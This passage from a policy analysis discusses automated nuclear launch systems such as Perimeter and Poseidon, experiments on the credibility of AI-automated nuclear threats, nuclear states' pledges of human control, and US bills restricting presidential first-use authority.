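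"Automatically" could mean that a computer fires the missiles, or that officers must launch them without waiting for another order, which would be a form of pre-delegation. North Korea has not publicly shown that it has such a computer, and it may prefer to keep its enemies uncertain.

The law's trigger is broader than Perimeter's, because the command system could be in danger before any nuclear weapon had exploded, for example from a conventional attack on a bunker or a cyberattack on communications. North Korean officers might have to judge within minutes whether a lost communications link was the start of such an attack. South Korea plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. The law may deter such a strike, but it also makes a failed or misread conventional strike more dangerous.

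Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear weapon without a crew, but that does not mean a machine decides whether to use it. Putin presented it in 2018 as an underwater drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started. Schwartz and Horowitz include underwater drones among the new Russian weapons meant to get around missile defences.

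If a person orders the launch and chooses the target, Poseidon fits the usual idea of human control. But at 100 km/h it would need about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. The war might end during that time, and Moscow might be unable to call the weapon back because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. Poseidon is also far too slow for a disarming strike, because bombers and launchers could disperse long before it arrived. It makes more sense for retaliation against coastal targets.

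| System | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Detects an attack and passes on launch authority or orders | Activate it beforehand and carry out the launch |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Unknown | Decide on the plan in advance, and perhaps carry it out |
| Poseidon | Carries the warhead to its target | Order the launch |
| Fully automated launch | Detects the trigger and fires | Activate it beforehand |

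### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a government could also automate a threat to win a dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

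Nuclear threats between two countries that can both retaliate are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A computer has no fear of dying, so if an enemy believes the computer will fire, it may back down from a threat it would have dismissed from a person.

To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin kept the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders and, in the automated version, that Russia had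 turned the system on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. The automated threat added 12.3 percentage points to their estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO fought back. Strong opposition to fighting back rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. But 42 to 47 percent of participants supported military action, depending on the version.

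The automated version had stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that line for a second experiment in February 2024, because a leader might be able to override a real system. Among about 1,060 members of the public, the automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

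The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British parliament. The researchers showed each MP both versions, in random order, to get more information from such a small group.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO fights | 12 points higher | higher | no difference (about 39%) |
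| Support for fighting back | lower | no significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to a real crisis and the hardest to explain. They became less willing to fight even though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates of that risk because the system was unfamiliar and nobody could bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

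The result is also small, since nine percent of 117 is about ten people, and MPs who saw both versions could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the experiments as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first experiment found both effects.

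The MPs' 39 percent estimate of the chance of a launch also suggests that they had some doubts about the machine. If they had been sure that it was on, worked and could not be overridden, their estimate should have been close to 100 percent.

A real government would find it harder to persuade its enemies than Putin did in the story, where intelligence agencies confirmed everything. If people thought there was only an even chance that the system was on, the 12-point effect in the first experiment might shrink to about six points. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a government could make its claim more credible with a demonstration or public statements, or deliberately leave the matter unclear.

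The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make people see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. The first experiment found none of these effects. The ordinary nuclear threat may already have alarmed people so much that automation could add little. If so, a government that automated its threats might face less political backlash than they had expected.

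### The price of an error

The system in the experiment would have been much more dangerous than Perimeter, because it would fire on warning of a conventional attack. NATO aircraft taking off for a patrol might look like strike aircraft deploying, and a Ukrainian missile could look like a NATO one.

Automatic launch would be risky even with a fairly reliable warning system. Suppose the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 in normal times and on one day in 1,000 in a crisis. If the government leaves automatic launch on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. If it leaves automatic launch on for ten years at the normal rate, the chance is about 31 percent.

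The gain looks small by comparison. A generous assumption is that the nine-point change among MPs would make NATO nine percentage points more likely to stay out of the war. Even then, with a 3 percent risk of accidental nuclear war, the threat would be worthwhile only if the leader cared at least a third as much about keeping NATO out as about avoiding nuclear war. This leaves out the chance that NATO would fight anyway, in which case the machine would launch even if the leader had changed his mind.

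Leaders also like to keep decisions for themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this, along with the risk of escalation, may make leaders reluctant to build or activate such a system. A leader could keep a way to switch it off in order to be able to back down, but an enemy who knew about the switch would take the threat less seriously.

Leaders may worry less about accidents than the public does. The MPs did not think automation made an accidental launch significantly more likely, perhaps because they assumed a government would test such a system thoroughly. Some leaders might also see the risk of an accident as useful because it gives the other side another reason to back down.

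Automation is therefore most tempting to a government that already expects to lose a war or have its leaders killed. Such a government may face a greater risk of disaster without automation than with it. Most nuclear powers are not in that position in peacetime, so they can more easily promise to keep people in control.

### What governments have promised

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made some kind of statement supporting human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last updated in July 2026. It lists none from North Korea or Israel.

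France, Britain and the United States made one of the broadest promises in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 covered only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

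Russia took longer to address nuclear weapons specifically. In its comments on military AI at the UN in December 2024, it called human control an important limit but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. In 2026 it reported to the NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

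| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | Agreement with the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
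| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons", with oversight by top leaders |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

Pakistan's statement is weaker than the table suggests, since it only supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it. China's November 2025 white paper called more broadly for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but the passage did not explain which systems were relevant.

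#### In US law

Congress's policy statement on AI, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, is narrower than the executive branch's promises of 2022 and 2026. It upholds the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision, while those promises also cover the information that leads to the decision.

Congress wrote only that AI "should not compromise" this principle, which is weaker than a ban. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House proposed a ban in 2023, but it did not become law. Their bill would have stopped the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

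A ban on spending would be easier to enforce than a statement of principle, because Congress controls the money and can question officials about particular programmes. But lawyers would still have to decide what "meaningful" control required. Giving a person ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might be enough under some readings but not others.

### Refusing to make the promise together

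On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution about AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China did not support it either.

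Four of these countries had already promised much of what the Assembly wanted. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the American, Chinese, French and British promises and urges other countries to make similar ones.

However, the resolution demands human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems as a whole, not only of the launch decision. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies showing how they will do this, and to report voluntarily on the results. Governments that keep such systems secret may have objected to that, or to the opening lines, which call the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

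American officials gave a clearer reason for rejecting another resolution, on military AI in general, which passed with only five votes against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that they said it risked leading to a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. The change suggests that the Trump administration objected more to international rules on AI than to human control of nuclear weapons, which it reaffirmed in May 2026.

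The NPT review conference that spring also failed to produce a joint promise. The first draft of its final document mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The drafters had removed this by the last version, along with a reference to the risks of entanglement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The remaining text referred only to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

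Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that only Russia opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command. If so, Russia rejected a shared commitment at the same conference where it described human judgement as decisive in its own forces. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, found that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their nuclear weapons.

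The conference ended on 22 May without adopting even the weakened document, largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Keeping the line about human control would therefore not have produced an agreed promise, but it would have shown that the nuclear powers could accept the same wording.

### What the promises leave open

The Pentagon has defined a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that needs a person to select and authorise specific targets. If a person can only step in to stop the weapon, that person is "on the loop". Governments often use "human control" without specifying which they mean.

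A state could build a system like Perimeter and still claim to be keeping Biden and Xi's promise that a human would control the decision to launch. In Perimeter, a machine determined whether the country was under attack and its leaders were dead. If an official in a bunker could then decide whether to launch, a human still controlled the decision.

The broader American, British and French wording covers "informing" a decision, so it should apply to early warning and intelligence. But it commits them only to human control and involvement. The analyst who used a chatbot to investigate the Chinese ship was involved throughout, and so were the officers who acted on the report. A government could keep this promise too and still give its president false information.

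The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse vast streams of data. Kimball (2026) quotes the statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates. This use of AI does not conflict with the US promise, but it makes it more urgent to define "human control" over information.

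Countries also define "nuclear command system" differently. In China the term mainly refers to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting events, planning, deciding and directing forces. If both countries promised to keep their command systems under human control, they might therefore be promising different things. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) conclude in a SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight.

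Neither the agreement between Biden and Xi nor the other promises limit the use of AI to hunt an enemy's submarines or mobile launchers.

### Can anyone check?

There is no known way to verify that a state keeps humans in control. Inspectors can count silos and bombers, and satellites can photograph many of them, but neither can observe the software that controls what happens after an alarm. To examine it, foreign inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and they might learn how to block a launch order. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

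A test launch would not settle the matter either, because showing that a missile fires when two people turn their keys does not rule out other ways of firing it.

A government trying to frighten its enemies with automation cannot easily prove that its machine is on. That may discourage bluffing, but an enemy might wrongly dismiss a real automatic system, or wrongly fear that one exists and try to destroy it first.

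For now, the promises depend mainly on leaders' wish to keep control for themselves. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them, citing Perimeter as a precedent. The most doubtful case is a state under severe pressure, which might gain the most from automation and would be unlikely to admit inspectors.

### Building confidence without verification

Confidence-building measures are steps such as talks, notifications and agreed procedures that help rivals avoid an accidental war. They require less proof than an arms treaty does. Sixty countries have endorsed one such measure, a 2023 US-led political declaration on the responsible use of military AI. Horowitz suggests that a further agreement could cover human involvement in early warning, which most promises about launch decisions leave out.

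He also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. The new agreement would give countries a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. This could help the United States and China decide whether a drone's behaviour was an attack or a malfunction, although each would have to believe the other's explanation.

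Su and colleagues propose that nuclear states first identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. They also recommend safety standards, reliability testing and modest goals that countries could reach soon. Non-nuclear countries could take part through existing meetings, such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. This approach might produce more agreement than another argument over "meaningful human control", because specific features are easier to discuss than a general principle.

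*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) makes more ambitious proposals. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants a formal and preferably binding commitment to human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Technical experts would discuss "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Armed forces would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. He also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to use whatever control they have.

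Firebreaks may be the easiest of these to adopt, because a country benefits from preventing its own accidental launch even if its rivals do nothing. For example, engineers could physically separate the software that analyses warnings from the equipment that sends launch orders, so that a person had to carry the message between them. The barrier would also protect other countries, even though their governments could not confirm that it existed.

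Independent audits would be harder to arrange. A government might allow its own cleared experts to inspect its command system, as the United States has done in its fail-safe reviews, but would probably refuse foreign inspectors. It could publish a summary of the findings, including which steps in a launch require a person and what information that person sees. Rivals would have to take much of the summary on trust, though they could ask about anything it left out.

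## Would changing the president's authority reduce the danger?

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons still allows one person to decide alone whether to launch them. Several members of Congress and former officials want to change how the United States makes that decision. Some would require other people to agree to a launch, while others would give the president more time to decide or rule out certain launches.

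Concern about the president's sole authority grew during the war with Iran. In April 2026, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his demands, according to the appeal *More than 200 Organizations and Experts Call for an End* (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In October, a similar appeal urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). A few days later, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson wrote that Trump might be within days of a nuclear strike on an underground Iranian site. Carlson offered no evidence, as Cole (2026) notes in *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot*, and no strike followed.

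### The two bills

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, first proposed their bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president. The current version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would ban federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had both declared war and expressly authorised that strike.

Under the bill, a strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there has been "a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The bill does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the president could launch on warning once both officials had confirmed that missiles were in flight, or would have to wait until one exploded.

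Read literally, the bill also doesn't require the target to be the country that attacked. If a North Korean warhead exploded in South Korea, the bill would no longer restrict an American nuclear strike on China.

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, has proposed a weaker restriction. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would require the defence secretary to certify to the Speaker of the House and the majority and minority leaders of both houses that the president's decision is "valid and legal". These leaders could not block the strike. The secretary would have to send the certificate no more than seven days before the strike, but the bill sets no minimum notice, so it could arrive a minute before the launch.

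The president would not need a certificate in a declared war, in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". That scenario begins when American sensors detect one missile, nuclear or conventional, heading for American or allied territory. In a Korean war, one conventional missile fired at the South would meet the definition, and the bill does not specify when the scenario would end.

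In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) accepts that critics have valid points when they argue that the bill ties the president's hands, and also when they argue that this exception weakens it too much. He defends the bill as a first step and "not an onerous hurdle". According to a background paper from Rep. Scott Peters's office, the exceptions are there so that nobody can read the bill as interfering with defence against a nuclear attack.

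### Consent, consultation and policy

Congress could instead give another official a veto over any first strike. Peters describes his bill as requiring the defence secretary's "concurrence", but the secretary would certify only that the strike was legal. A secretary with a veto could also stop a legal but disastrous strike. The vice president would be more independent, because the president can dismiss a defence secretary or attorney general but not a vice president.

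NTI's co-chairs, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn, would leave the launch decision with the president but improve the preparation for it. They recommend better executive-branch planning and better procedures for consulting and briefing Congress, so that leaders think about nuclear use before a crisis and deliberate during one. They also want changes to nuclear forces and policy that would give American and Russian leaders more than minutes to decide.

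A no-first-use policy would be a promise never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. It would be stricter than the Markey-Lieu bill, under which Congress could still authorise a first strike, but easier to undo, because a president could adopt or drop it without Congress. In December 2024, Markey and Lieu asked Joe Biden to require congressional approval for first use on his own authority. He did not act, according to *Sole control*, an article by Pentz Gunter for the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. If he had, Trump could have reversed the change on taking office, less than six weeks after the request.

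A president could also end launch on warning and retaliate only after proof that nuclear warheads had exploded. This too could begin as a policy. To make it last, the armed forces could stop training for rapid launches, or the United States could retire its silo missiles, the only ones an incoming attack would be likely to destroy within minutes.

### Four ways a launch could happen

A president might order a first strike on impulse, react to a false warning, or strike first because AI-assisted intelligence wrongly indicates that an enemy is about to attack. A new rule should not prevent the president from retaliating against a real surprise attack.

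| Proposal | Impulsive first strike | False warning of attack | Preemptive strike on AI-assisted intelligence | Real surprise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey-Lieu bill | Illegal without Congress, but officers would have to refuse | Depends on the meaning of "nuclear strike" | Illegal without Congress | Retaliation allowed once two officials confirm the attack |
| Peters bill | Blocked only if the defence secretary won't certify it | No change | Secretary may trust the same report | No change |
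| Another official's consent to first use | Blocked if the official refuses | No change if the rule exempts launch on warning | Helps if the official questions the evidence | No change |
| Moniz and Nunn's consultation measures | Advisers may dissuade the president | Little time to consult | Time to check the evidence | Little time to consult |
| No-first-use policy | Forbidden, but the president can drop the policy | No change | Forbidden, but the president can drop the policy | Retaliation allowed |
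| End to launch on warning | No change | Prevents a launch before any explosion | No direct change | Silo missiles probably lost, submarines retaliate |

#### An impulsive order

Knight-Boyle gives reasons for concern about presidents of both parties. Richard Nixon drank heavily near the end of his presidency, John F. Kennedy took strong painkillers, and Ronald Reagan was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

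A ban on spending would mainly make the order illegal. It would not physically stop a launch, because the government has already bought the missiles and pays the crews whether or not they fire. Officers can currently presume that a launch order is lawful unless it is obviously unlawful. Under the Markey-Lieu bill, senior officers would need to know only whether Congress had authorised the strike and whether the two officials had confirmed a nuclear attack. They could usually tell easily whether Congress had authorised it, because Congress has not declared war since 1942. Only senior officers would know whether the officials had confirmed an attack, so the duty to refuse would still fall mainly on them.

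The Peters bill would make the outcome depend more on the defence secretary, whose refusal to certify an order would make it illegal but whose agreement would give officers a further reason to obey.

#### A false warning

The Peters bill does not protect against a false warning. If it had been law in June 1980 and officers had believed that month's computer alarm, they would have concluded that the launch-on-warning exception applied, and the defence secretary would not have had to certify anything.

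A no-first-use policy would not help either. A president who thinks enemy missiles are on the way will believe that the enemy has already used nuclear weapons first, and will see a US launch as retaliation.

Requiring another official's consent would help only if the rule also covered retaliation. Even then, the official would see the same false data as the president, but might ask whether the satellite and radar data matched. Moniz and Nunn's consultation procedures would have the same benefit, but a president with eight minutes to decide has little time to consult advisers or obtain consent. Moniz and Nunn's proposals to lengthen the decision time address the problem more directly.

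Only ending launch on warning would reliably prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 all ended when officers dismissed them or, at the latest, when no missiles arrived.

#### Preemption on bad intelligence

A false report of an imminent attack would make a first strike easier to certify as legal, because self-defence is the best legal argument for striking first and the secretary would judge the law from the facts in the report. If the error came from a chatbot, as it did with the Chinese ship, even an honest secretary might certify the strike.

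The Markey-Lieu bill would force the president to persuade a majority in each house of Congress before ordering a nuclear first strike, which would take time and expose the evidence to people with reasons to doubt it. But Congress might believe the same mistaken intelligence as the president. In October 2002 it authorised war with Iraq after intelligence agencies wrongly reported that the country had chemical and biological weapons.

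Consultation is most useful in this case because there may be hours or days to check. Officials could ask to see the original intercepts and ask whether anyone had used AI to interpret them. The officers called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after looking at the underlying intelligence.

Ending launch on warning could make preemption slightly more tempting for the United States. If silo missiles could not be launched until enemy warheads landed, an enemy's first strike would destroy more of them. In the earlier model of preemption, this raises C2, the loss from being struck first. The effect should be small as long as submarines carry most of the deployed warheads and stay hidden.

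#### A real attack

Under the Markey-Lieu bill, retaliation would count as first use if an explosion in Washington killed the defence secretary and the chairman before they could confirm the attack. Acting officials might take their places, but the bill does not provide for this. Naming deputies who could confirm the attack would fix this flaw. Peters's exception for retaliation does not require any official to confirm the attack.

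### Can Congress limit the commander in chief?

Opponents argue that Congress may decide whether the country goes to war, but that the president, as commander in chief, decides how to fight it. This argument is strongest against the Markey-Lieu bill when Congress has already declared war, because the bill would still require Congress to authorise a nuclear first strike, which comes close to choosing the president's weapons. Opponents could also object to the Peters bill because it would make a president's order depend on a subordinate's signature.

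The bill's sponsors reply that a nuclear first strike is so destructive that it starts a new kind of war, even if the country is already at war. The Center for Public Integrity reports that three former officials suggested at a 2017 Senate hearing that any launch not in response to an attack on the United States would be an act of war requiring Congress's approval, though it adds that others dispute this. Representative John Garamendi argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress's constitutional role in war and peace makes it responsible for policies on both acquiring and using nuclear weapons.

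Congress also controls spending, which is why both bills are written as limits on funds. Because Congress can refuse to buy a weapon, the bills' supporters think it can also buy one on condition that the president doesn't use it first. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to before a president orders a strike.

Even a valid law may not bind a president who interprets it narrowly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. For the Iran war that deadline was 1 May 2026, according to the campaign group Demand Progress. The administration told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" that day. Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026) objects to this "exceedingly narrow" reading of "hostilities", pointing out that a week later more than 15,000 American troops remained deployed, and over 200 aircraft and 20 warships were enforcing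 a blockade. The Markey-Lieu bill's failure to define "nuclear strike" is therefore a serious weakness, because a government could dispute the meaning of that term too.

### Delay, allies and loyal officials

Requiring a second person's consent could delay or prevent retaliation, since even one person can be hard to reach. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff separated him from his military aide and threw away the clothes that held his code card. If a president and another official could each be reached 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, both could be reached only 81 percent of the time.

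This is a good reason to exempt retaliation, as both bills try to do. For first use, the hardest case is a small nuclear power that really is preparing to fire. Congress might need days to debate a declaration of war, and the debate would warn the enemy, which could then disperse its launchers or fire sooner. But the bills restrict only nuclear weapons, so the president could still order a conventional attack. Such an attack might miss launchers sheltered underground, as American and Israeli strikes did in Iran. It is also doubtful whether a nuclear strike could reliably destroy all of them.

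Allies have a different objection, mainly to a no-first-use policy. South Korea and the Baltic states could face a conventional invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour, and the American threat to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, is supposed to deter it. Without that threat, an enemy might expect to win a conventional war before American reinforcements arrived, and an ally might decide to build its own nuclear weapons. More nuclear states would mean more chances for accidents and false alarms.

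Supporters of no first use reply that the threat to use nuclear weapons first was never very believable, since carrying it out against Russia or China would invite retaliation against American cities. More conventional forces near the front might reassure allies better. A believable promise would also make a rival that feared a disarming strike less likely to expect one in a crisis. But it is hard to get rivals to believe such a promise. China has pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials do not trust that pledge. If allies believed an American promise but rivals didn't, it would alarm the allies without reassuring the rivals.

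Critics of the Peters bill can point out that presidents choose their defence secretaries and can replace them. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, but the next official in line fired him the same evening. Pentz Gunter worries about a "compliant cabinet and Congress". If both were compliant, even the Markey-Lieu bill would offer little protection.

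Jack Goldsmith, the former government lawyer who doubts that legal advice would restrain Trump, also doubts that the existing launch system is an effective check on a president. In Executive Functions, he recalls writing with Bob Bauer in their book *After Trump* that the system is "not designed to check unreasonable, irrational, or impulsive presidential commands".

The 1973 case also gives some support to the other side, because two of Nixon's appointees refused. A secretary who has to sign a certificate addressed to opposition leaders may hesitate more than one who can let an order pass without saying anything. Even a few hours spent finding a willing replacement could give a president time to calm down. An order too urgent to allow that delay would probably involve the missiles that the Peters bill exempts.

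### Why waiting depends on submarines

Better sensing could make it harder to end launch on warning. A government that thinks drones or fast missiles could destroy its silos and kill its leaders has more reason to launch while it still can. If it also begins to doubt that its submarines are hidden, waiting looks even riskier.

Suppose an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real, as in the most dangerous row of the earlier table of false alarms. Let *s* be the chance that submarines survive and receive an order to retaliate, V the harm from being unable to retaliate, and W the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. If waiting means losing the silo missiles, the expected harm from waiting is 0.91 × (1 − *s*) × V. The expected harm from launching is 0.09 × W.

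If a president considers the two harms equal, launching looks better only when *s* is below about 90 percent. If V is a fifth of W, *s* must be below about 51 percent. V may well be much smaller than W, because retaliating after deterrence has failed would not save the people under attack. If V is no greater than W, an alarm that is 50 percent likely to be real never justifies launching.

American submarines are the hardest in the world to find, so *s* should be high if communications work. If the roughly 970 warheads on submarines are spread evenly over 12 boats, each boat carries about 80, and four boats on patrol carry about 320. That is more than ten times the number of surviving Chinese warheads that CSIS called devastating to American cities.

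Opponents of ending launch on warning reply that the change would make US silos a more attractive target. Russia could aim two warheads at each of the 400 silos and expect to destroy most of them. That would take 800 warheads, about 45 percent of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed, and US submarines at sea could still retaliate.

As with preemption, belief matters as much as the truth, so an exaggerated claim about finding submarines could persuade a president to keep launch on warning. Officials who think an attack could kill everyone with launch authority will also want either a fast launch or permission for others to order one. Command aircraft and a clear line of succession can protect that authority at less risk.

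An American decision to wait would not stop Russia or China from launching on warning. Both depend more on land-based missiles than the United States does, and their submarines are easier to threaten, so their leaders may have less confidence in waiting. That is one reason Moniz and Nunn want both American and Russian leaders to have more time to decide.

### What the new Congress can do

Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026 and had only Democratic support, according to PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* and its overview of H.R. 3564. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

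Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so they will be able to hold hearings on the bills and bring them to a vote. But Trump could veto either one, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In June 2026, the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to order American troops out of the war with Iran (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026). The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on.

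Congress could also attach a restriction to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. In this year's drafts, however, Senate committee members proposed two new short-range nuclear weapons that the Pentagon had not asked for, according to *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (Liang, 2026).

Congressional oversight does not require the president's signature. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is reviewing nuclear strategy internally, and that a senior official, Elbridge Colby, has told senators that it is "increasing options available to the President". The House committee's draft would require the president to report on changes resulting from such a review 60 days before making them. Existing law requires this only after a formal nuclear posture review, which the administration chose not to hold.

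*The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) calls for Congress to take firmer control of the Pentagon generally. Goldsmith thought during the war that changing the law was "not on the table" and wanted Congress to question the White House about its aims, including extreme scenarios. A committee could ask in a closed hearing whether a president would launch on warning, whether AI had helped prepare the intelligence behind any nuclear option, and who would be on the call. The answers would not bind a president, but officials would have to think through the questions before a crisis.

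### What the public thinks

The best evidence of public support for the Markey-Lieu approach is a 2019 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which gave 2,264 registered voters arguments for and against each policy before asking for their views. Sixty-eight percent supported requiring Congress's approval and a declaration of war before first use, including 59 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to CISSM's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Favor Prohibiting President from Using Nuclear Weapons First*. Trump was president at the time, so most Republican respondents were willing to limit a president of their own party, but only one of the 55 House cosponsors of that year's bill was a Republican.

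Later polls suggest that opinions depend heavily on who is president. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Majority in the U.S. Interested in Boosting Their Nuclear Knowledge* (2023) describes a survey in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. El Baz's *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* reports that, while Biden was in office, 73 percent of Republicans were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48 percent of Democrats.

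AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) found that 59 percent of adults had little or no trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, including 92 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans. The poll was conducted in February 2026, days before the war with Iran. The question was about Trump, not the launch system, so the two polls are not directly comparable, but the parties had clearly switched positions.

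Support may also fall once fighting begins. IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, found that Republican support for requiring Congress to approve military force dropped sharply after recent military action, in one example from about 59 percent to 26 percent. A majority that favors a limit in a calm year may therefore not last into a crisis, when the limit would matter.

The 2019 survey also indirectly addressed launch on warning. Majorities in both parties favoured phasing out silo missiles after hearing that the missiles were vulnerable to attack and that submarines might one day be vulnerable too. More than 80 percent still wanted the United States to have enough nuclear weapons to make any attack on it a losing choice.
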